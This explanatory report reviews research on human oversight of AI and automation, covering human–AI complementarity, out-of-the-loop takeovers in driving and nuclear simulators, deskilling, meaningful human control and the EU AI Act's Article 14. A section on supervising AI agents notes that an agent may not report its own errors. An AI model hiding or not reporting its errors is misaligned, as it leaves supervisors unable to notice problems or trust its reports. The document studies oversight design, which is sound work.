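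Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are relevant to overseeing AI and that both people and models often fail, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people recruited online were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. They often erred on different items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The groups' mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's than Google's Gemini's did, which made the people a better second opinion than another AI.

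Shi and colleagues then showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet alone got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. The assistance seems to have made people's answers more like the model's, which removed much of what they could have added. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause. They also tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for choosing between human and AI answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

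One way to preserve people's independence is to keep the AI's answer from them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which the person and the AI judge separately and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. It reports that this outperformed giving people explained AI advice, in a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. People who disagreed with correct advice often refused to adopt it, whereas the tiebreaker frequently sided with the AI. The procedure requires an extra judgement whenever the person and the AI disagree, and outperforming people who receive advice does not show that it outperforms the AI alone.

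In creative work, people can contribute less if they only approve what the AI produces. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative text with AI, which all took about the same time. When the AI led every stage and people mainly accepted or rejected its output, the texts were worse and more alike, and the writers were less satisfied. Tang and colleagues had found better results when the AI led, but their system prompted people for judgement and information, which may explain the difference.

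### A framework for combining strengths

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026, PNAS Nexus) offers a framework for deciding what people and AI should each contribute. The framework draws on research into how human groups think together and covers three functions and the coordination that connects them.

- **Reasoning:** the AI checks consistency, raises alternatives and points out hidden assumptions. People interpret the context, weigh values and take responsibility.
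- **Memory:** the AI stores and retrieves past decisions and keeps track of who knows what. People check its sources and add practical knowledge that nobody has written down.
- **Attention:** the AI scans large amounts of data and flags anomalies. People deal with unfamiliar or ambiguous cases and decide when priorities should change.
- **Coordination:** people decide who has authority and when a case must go to someone else. The AI monitors the workflow and keeps records.

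In their example of loan approvals, the AI scores all applications, while loan officers decide the borderline cases and explain decisions to applicants. This resembles Fitts's list but adds rules for disagreement, training and review after mistakes.

Gonzalez and colleagues want researchers to measure speed, accuracy and trust, as well as how the team works: whether its members pursue the same goals, how they divide the labour, whether the workload is balanced, and how often they recover from errors. Suppose two loan offices both make the right decision 90% of the time, but officers in one catch many of the AI's mistakes while those in the other approve whatever it recommends. Their accuracy would not differ until the economy changed and the AI's scores became less reliable.

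The framework reports no new experiment, and it doesn't define its measures precisely enough for two laboratories to calculate them in the same way. Its account of where pairs do best is also doubtful. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence of gains in complex, uncertain tasks, and they name classification and diagnosis among the most promising. But the meta-analysis found average losses in tasks where people chose between options, which include most classification. The framework is better supported as a list of things to design and measure than as a prediction of success. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes.

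### When the AI is usually right

If an AI system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer changes fewer than ten of the 80 correct answers to wrong ones. If a better system is wrong in only two cases and the reviewer again corrects half, spoiling just one of the 98 correct answers cancels the benefit. Reviewers therefore have to be much more selective about overruling the AI as it improves.

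Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct it will probably make care worse. They expect physicians to override good advice, as experts are especially prone to do, and to lose skill as they rely on AI. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

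They rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly shows that accuracy suffers when a stronger AI only advises and a person makes the final decision. Other arrangements might do better. The essay acknowledges that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated examinations, and two of its authors have financial interests in medical AI. Reviews of clinical studies nevertheless reach broadly similar conclusions. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found across 52 studies that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity was rare. One exception is a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, covered in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, in which physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases.

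Defenders of human involvement reply that accuracy is only part of the job. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say AI should support physicians, not replace them. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people must make the ethical decisions because an AI system can't bear responsibility for harm. *Metis AI* (2026) adds that in some work the person does the task instead of checking the AI's work. An AI system can estimate an operation's chance of success, but a doctor and a patient still have to discuss whether the patient would accept the risk, and that discussion can't be scored against a correct answer.

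This is a good reason to let people make such decisions, but not to expect them to catch the AI's factual errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not significantly protect them. A hospital that made doctors sign every AI diagnosis would have someone to hold responsible, but its patients might receive worse diagnoses. The hospital could instead ask doctors to give the AI information it lacks before it answers, and leave the choice of treatment to doctor and patient.

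Even the claim that review makes diagnosis worse depends on how people value different errors. If a reviewer finds one tumour that the AI missed and orders five unnecessary scans, the pair makes four more errors than the AI alone. But a patient might accept five extra scans for one earlier diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences, and someone has to choose those weights before researchers can say whether the pair did better.

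## Can people step in when AI fails?

A doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnoses can look at each case before anything happens to the patient, but someone who supervises a machine that acts by itself may have nothing to do for an hour and then a few seconds to take over. Researchers call such a person "out of the loop" when they have stopped following what the machine is doing. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition by Merat and colleagues. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, and one who watches while the car steers is on the loop. A driver who doesn't watch is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these as degrees of engagement without sharp boundaries.

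### From inactivity to a late takeover

The usual explanation is that automation leaves drivers with less to do, so they pay less attention and have poorer situation awareness. They then take over late or do the wrong thing when the automation fails. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises research behind this explanation. People supervising a car pick up their phones, and their minds wander when the drive is monotonous, so they may not regain awareness in time in an emergency.

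Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings on partially automated driving as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, drivers of automated cars who were also doing something unrelated to driving had poorer awareness than people driving by hand.

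Drivers supervising an automated car can be slow to step in even when they are watching the road. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people in a simulator who either drove by hand or supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When a hazard developed, the supervising drivers braked or steered significantly later and came closer to a collision. Most people driving by hand acted before the hazard became urgent. Only one comparison showed a difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and the researchers thought chance could explain it.

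### Freezing the simulation

To test the chain, researchers have to measure awareness separately from performance. The best-known method is Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions that cover Endsley's three levels of awareness. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether the climb is too steep, and predict which other aircraft will come close in the next two minutes. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

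This gives a score that doesn't depend on how well the pilot flies. It can also show which part of awareness is missing, since a pilot may know every number on the display and still not anticipate what will happen next.

Critics object that a test with blank screens measures memory. A competent pilot may not remember the exact fuel level because the gauge is always there to read. They argue that awareness is partly knowing where and when to look, and blanking the screens removes the displays the pilot relies on. Endsley answers that experienced operators keep updating a mental picture as they work, so they can report it when the simulation stops. That is plausible for information they are actively using, but less convincing for a value they would look up only if they needed it.

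In another method, researchers leave the displays on, ask the question during the task and time the answer. A pilot who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should reply quickly. But a slow reply may only mean that the pilot was busy, so response time depends on workload as well as awareness. Both methods also interrupt the job, and a question about fuel may prompt the pilot to start watching it. The choice of method matters a great deal in the field's main dispute about takeovers.

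### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, each comparing two or more degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The researchers expected more automation to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

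Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
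|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the expected direction, though the workload result was just short of statistical significance. The correlations show how consistently the measures rose or fell, but not by how much, so a correlation of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of half a second or half a minute.

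The researchers also looked for a point at which the harm increases. In six experiments, the more automated version went beyond analysing information and helped to choose the action. The correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown in these experiments was −0.90. This suggests that people recover better if they keep making at least some decisions, perhaps because choosing an action makes them think about the situation. However, the results listed for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is a weak basis for a design rule.

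The awareness figure has a different weakness, because the researchers used direct tests such as SAGAT but also counted certain errors, including following the machine's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. Those errors can't also be used as evidence that poor awareness caused them.

### Trained crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with software that could carry out more or less of each procedure. Contrary to the prediction, awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure. They advised designers to be cautious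 about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion. One objection is that the simulated failure was a relief valve stuck open, while the procedure software worked as intended. Software that helps crews manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve, but that would be little evidence of how crews perform when the software itself breaks down or gives them wrong advice.

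The defence is that the software could not continue its procedure once the valve had stuck, so the crew lost its help anyway. Real automation often fails in this way, because of a faulty sensor or valve elsewhere in the plant, so the point about realism is fair. But the experiment didn't test software that recommends the wrong step, which, unlike software that can't proceed, gives the crew no reason to investigate.

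The awareness measure is the weakest part of the nuclear study. After each scenario, crew members rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings collected after the scenario also can't establish what the operator understood when the valve first stuck. The researchers could have tested this by freezing the simulation and asking the crew questions, but that would have interrupted a realistic emergency.

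Only eight crews took part, each working at all four degrees of automation, so the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The researchers therefore added data from two further scenarios, which they calculated gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. They still found no reliable difference in response time or performance. This considerably strengthens their case on failures, but it doesn't strengthen the awareness measure.

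The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight because the crews were asked directly about the disputed effect. The crews may have been reacting to unfamiliar software, but they may also have noticed a risk that the study missed because it used only four scenarios. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the claimed benefit of automation with its drawback.

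Several differences could explain why the two sets of results disagree. Licensed operators have practised for emergencies and have written procedures to follow, and a crew of three can notice more than one person can. Students in a laboratory usually have a simpler task and little idea of why the machine might fail. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can predict performance in one from experiments on the other. If they are right, adding more student experiments to the meta-analysis would not resolve the disagreement.

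The nuclear crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so they had reason to expect one after the first. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people the same task, vary its complexity, and make the automation fail only once. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often mention lost awareness, so professionals clearly lose it too. But accident reports leave out the flights on which a crew took over successfully, so they can't show whether more automation makes a failed takeover more likely.

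The meta-analysis is evidence of a real risk in fairly simple tasks, but the nuclear study gives good reason to doubt that the risk grows with automation in every job. Neither study supports a general rule about how much to automate.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The Volvo Cars study in which almost 30% of drivers hit an object shows another way for a takeover to fail. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crash figure comes from two of these, in which 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself. In a version of the "Wizard of Oz" method, a safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled the car.

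Before setting off, the drivers learned that the test car might not respond to objects in its lane and that they had to intervene when necessary. They then followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. At the end, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

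Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, and they were looking at the object when they did. Pipkorn and colleagues studied the video second by second and found that drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake. Some never touched the wheel. Thirty drivers had been required to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this made no difference to how soon they responded.

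Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They had perceived the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do, a failure at Endsley's third level. They had apparently trusted half an hour of faultless driving more than the instructions. A reminder to watch the road can't correct that expectation. A display showing that the car had not detected the object might, but the driver would have to notice it and react within three seconds.

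Attention was still relevant. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined 54 of the drivers for warning signs in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead. Others had stared rigidly at the centre of the road or been slow to respond to reminders. The drivers may have been watching at the critical moment without having followed the drive closely enough to be ready.

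All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, but they gave this rating after encountering the obstacle, so the experience could have influenced it. All 76 drivers were supervising the automation, so the results don't show how many would have hit the obstacle while driving by hand. Still, the experiment contradicts the common assumption that a supervisor with open eyes and hands on the controls is ready to intervene.

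### Losing skill, or never acquiring it

The Volvo drivers had been passive for half an hour and still knew how to steer, but people who rely on automation for months or years may lose the ability to do the work at all, as Bainbridge warned. Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

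The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%).

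A fall of six percentage points could mean many missed growths, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers compared two periods and had no similar centres without AI for comparison. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in that period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could have lowered that figure too, but so could a change in the patients or the working conditions.

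Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing out growths, and looked less carefully when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but a doctor might correct a habit sooner than relearn a skill. A stronger study would give AI to randomly chosen doctors, then have all the doctors work without it for a while and compare the two groups.

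Beginners face a different risk, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

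Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy figures. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. People who worked without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations scored higher than those who just had the assistant write the code. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

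The experiment covered one short session and an immediate quiz, so it can't show whether the difference would last, or whether programmers who use AI every day would catch up by completing more projects. It does show that finishing a task with AI is poor evidence that a beginner could do the task, or check it, alone.

### Giving the work back

If inactivity causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to give people back some of the work. In adaptive automation, the division of labour between person and machine changes during the task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested one form in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a flight simulation handled two tasks themselves while automation monitored the engines. They also had to catch the automation's failures, which they did poorly during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines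 by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose engine monitoring had stayed automated throughout.

The benefit appeared whether everyone received the task at a fixed time or only those who had been performing badly did. A fixed schedule would be simpler to build because it needs no sensors or estimate of the person's state. But the experiment was a laboratory simulation, and an employer would need to know how long the improvement lasts to decide how often to hand the work back.

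Automation can also adapt in the opposite direction. *Adaptive automation* describes a driving simulator in which an eye tracker detected when the driver was looking at another task. In one condition the car took over the steering at those moments, and it stayed closer to the centre of the lane than when people steered throughout. The drives lasted under six minutes on an easy track without obstacles or other traffic, and participants received feedback on how well they did the other task. In real traffic, drivers might learn that the car will steer whenever they look away, and over time pay less attention to the road.

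Periodic practice, which Bainbridge recommended, addresses lost skill more directly. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that practice should include diagnosis and navigation, since pilots had largely kept their ability to steer by hand. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track how many adenomas each doctor finds. If detection recovered, that would suggest the sessions help, although patients might reasonably object to being examined without a tool that could help. Doctors could instead train on recorded examinations in which the growths are already known, without putting anyone at risk.

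Designers can also leave the decision to people, as the 2014 meta-analysis recommends when people must be able to take over. This gives up some of the routine benefit of automation but helps people recover better on the rare occasions when it fails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how bad the consequences are, which differ greatly between a spreadsheet and a reactor.

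### From cars and control rooms to AI agents

Unlike a driver, a person supervising an AI agent can often stop the work. Someone who notices that an agent is writing faulty software can pause it and spend the afternoon reading the code, without the three-second limit in the Volvo experiment. Time pressure returns when the agent is doing something that nobody can reverse, such as sending payments or emails.

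The supervisor of an agent has a harder time noticing a problem than the drivers did, because the drivers could see the object in front of them and an agent may not report its errors. Someone who takes over from an agent also inherits unfinished work that they did not plan. A programmer, unlike a driver who grabs the wheel on a familiar road, may have to understand a design they have never seen.

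The finding about expectations probably carries over best from driving to AI agents, because it concerns how people form beliefs about a machine after watching it succeed. An agent that has completed 50 tasks correctly gives its supervisor the same kind of reassurance as half an hour of faultless driving. Telling the supervisor that the agent may fail on the 51st task might be as ineffective as the instructions Volvo's drivers received.

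The degree-of-automation results are harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that gathers and analyses information, chooses what to do and acts is well past the boundary where the meta-analysis found the most harm. But the experiments behind that finding mostly used machines with one defined function, and the nuclear results show how uncertain the prediction is even for conventional automation. Cooke adds, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, that failures occur within systems of several people and machines, and that autonomy complicates the response.

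Practising without the agent makes sense for people who may have to do its work themselves. It helps less if the supervisor could never do that work, or if there is too much of it for any person to take over. The supervisor then needs to practise recognising trouble, stopping the agent and undoing its actions.

Researchers could adapt Endsley's method to find out how much a supervisor knows by pausing an agent partway through a project and asking the supervisor what the agent has changed, why, and what it will do next. The objection about memory would apply strongly, since the supervisor can look most of this up in the agent's records. A test closer to the job would time supervisors while they search those records for a planted error. Researchers could then compare people who had approved each step with people who had only read the final report, to see whether taking part in the decisions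 helps them step in.

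## What does meaningful human control require?

A person who approves every step of an AI agent's work doesn't necessarily control the result. "Meaningful human control" means more than a person's approval of a machine's decision. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone launches them.

### From weapons talks to two conditions

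Zamani (2025), in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, traces the term to a 2013 policy paper on Britain's approach to unmanned weapons. The paper called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but also used the phrase to identify weapons Britain should never develop. One contributor later explained that the phrase referred to a set of processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) report that it was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by May 2014.

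In a 2024 UN report, states listed what meaningful human control should include. People should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise the judgement the laws of war require. They should also be able to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. The United States objected that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. Zamani adds that some munitions can't be called back once activated, although it is fairly easy to establish who activated them.

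In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase exactly. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of going outdoors may see a good reason to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to go, so the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions it must meet.

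The first requirement is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can check this by asking whether the system would behave differently if the relevant facts were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It was tracking the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

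The second is *tracing*. At least one person who helped to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

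These conditions do not require anyone to make a decision at the last moment, and meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is why the commander is to blame.

### A caseworker with the final click

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant or refuse each claim. A caseworker sees the recommendation, a score and a short summary, and the recommendation takes effect only when she clicks "approve". She handles 120 claims in six hours, so she has three minutes for each, which isn't enough time to read the full file.

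The AI learned from old decisions that claims with missing payslips usually failed. One claimant has no payslips for March because his employer went bankrupt. The rules accept that explanation, so he is entitled to the money. The AI recommends refusal and the caseworker approves it. She would also have approved the refusal if he had been hiding his earnings, so the decision depended on the missing payslips and not on whether he was entitled. The office fails the tracking condition in the same way as the wolf classifier.

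The theory counts the caseworker as part of the system, so she could have corrected this. If she asked claimants to explain missing payslips, the outcome would depend on their answers even if the AI's recommendation didn't. The office could test for this by adding pairs of invented claims that differ only in the explanation and comparing the outcomes.

The office can fail the tracing condition too. The caseworker knows that claimants will hold her responsible, but nobody has told her how the AI treats missing payslips. The developers know about this weakness but assume caseworkers catch such cases and are responsible for them. The manager who bought the system assumes the developers solved any such problems. Nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and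 commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

If the manager learned about the weakness and accepted responsibility for the refusals, the office would meet the tracing condition even if the caseworker learned nothing new. It would still fail the tracking condition until someone changed how it handled missing payslips. An office could also meet both conditions without a person approving every claim, for example by automatically granting simple claims under rules that an informed manager had tested and sending the rest to people.

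The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons matter. A minister who wants to cut spending and a lawyer for claimants may weigh hardship differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such choices depend on values, and that the required degree of responsiveness depends on what the system is for. Two auditors could therefore apply the same definition to the same office and reach opposite conclusions, unless they first agreed on the relevant reasons and an acceptable rate of error.

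### What the person overseeing needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, including its designers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when one particular person's oversight is effective, taking its main purpose to be the reduction of risk. They propose four conditions, and the caseworker could lack any of them:

| Condition | What the person needs | How the caseworker could lack it |
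|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | Her manager routinely reverses her corrections |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | She sees a score but has no time to read the file |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Her mind wanders after 90 similar claims |
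| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, while giving other interests proper weight | She approves a doubtful refusal to meet her daily target |

Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a "reject" button whose result the manager always reverses. They regard the first three conditions as enough to make someone morally responsible. The fourth is separate because a responsible person can still be a bad overseer. A racist who reviews an AI system's university admissions may have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct unfair decisions, but use them to make the decisions less fair.

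The conditions help an employer see what a remedy might change. If the caseworker decided on a claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, the recommendation couldn't influence her first judgement. Training with known errors might help her recognise others. But a measure can also do both good and harm. If she has to justify every decision to overrule the AI, she may study those cases more carefully, or she may stop overruling it to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues present these effects as plausible and say that many of the links still need empirical research.

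*Fitting intentions* also depend on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, suggests that satisfying and motivating work would make such intentions more likely. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone whose interests conflict with the task.

The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much of each is required. A factory worker beside a robot may need an emergency stop, while someone reviewing university applications may only need to be able to disregard the AI's recommendation. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the definition weaker as a test. If "enough" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, an employer can't tell from the definition alone whether three minutes per claim is enough. The employer would have to plant errors and see whether caseworkers catch them. Ben Green,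 a critic of oversight rules whom Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. He worries that a human reviewer may otherwise mainly make a flawed system look acceptable.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose an audit finds that the caseworker approved 40 wrongful refusals. The office disciplines her but keeps the software and the three-minute target. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes. Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, the nearest person in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone planned it.

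A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas blaming the caseworker protects the managers and developers who had more power to prevent the refusals. It also leaves the cause of the mistakes in place, so the next caseworker will probably repeat them.

Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done. If she had the full file, plenty of time and real authority, and approved the refusals without looking, she is responsible even though the AI recommended them. If she lacked those things, her click shows only that she was the last person involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone to meet the tracing condition before the system goes into use, so that this person can prevent harm rather than just take the blame afterwards. They add that legal responsibility without the corresponding control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

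### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

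- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The caseworker's office would therefore have its own duties, in addition to the developer's.

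The text covers causal power and knowledge fairly well but has little on intentions. The item on automation bias is also weak, because it calls for overseers to be able to stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not prevent it. Some of Volvo's test drivers, for instance, crashed even though they had been warned about the car's limits. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out this one bias, when boredom, exhaustion and other biases can also undermine oversight. They also point out that the list covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the benefits office, the caseworker would need to know that the AI never received the information about the bankruptcy.

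European standards bodies are supposed to turn these general duties into technical requirements. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to have complied, but courts can still find its oversight ineffective. Sterz and colleagues therefore think courts will need a definition of effectiveness, and they offer one.

As of October 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery.

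### Certifying the machine beforehand

A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell in time that they should press it. Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that careful certification before use may protect people better than human control in the moment. Cummings calls meaningful human control ill-defined and perhaps a distraction. The phrase could mean launching a missile from 4,000 miles away, or watching the missile until impact and possibly having to make a decision under stress with seconds left.

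She supports this with a case from 1994, when American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had direct control of their weapons, but they were short of time, and a controller who knew about the helicopters had not passed the information on.

Cummings proposes two layers of certification. Commanders would first decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks guided missiles already meet this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged that machine-learning systems did not meet it for moving targets. She argues that if such a system ever met the standard, commanders would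 be obliged to use it.

Cummings's other main case shows a weakness in the first layer. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had used faulty maps and no one caught the mistake in review. People approved the wrong target even though they did so in advance, without the time pressure of combat. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

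The second layer depends on tests that didn't exist when she wrote. She acknowledged that engineers could not reliably predict when a learning system would misidentify something. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that developers should have assurance before they deploy a system widely, but can get complete assurance only by deploying it widely. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) adds that such systems meet situations that testing didn't cover, and proposes that certification start during early design and adapt as the system's uses change. It cites US drug regulation as evidence that certification can work this way, although regulators couldn't apply the same procedures directly to software.

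Suppose that in certification tests for the benefits office, the AI alone makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 claims and caseworkers make 700. Having 300 fewer mistakes is a strong reason to let the AI decide. But the 400 claimants whose claims it got wrong would still need someone with the power to correct the decision. If most of them were seasonal workers, the average would also hide an unfair pattern, and a change in the benefit rules could make the test results out of date.

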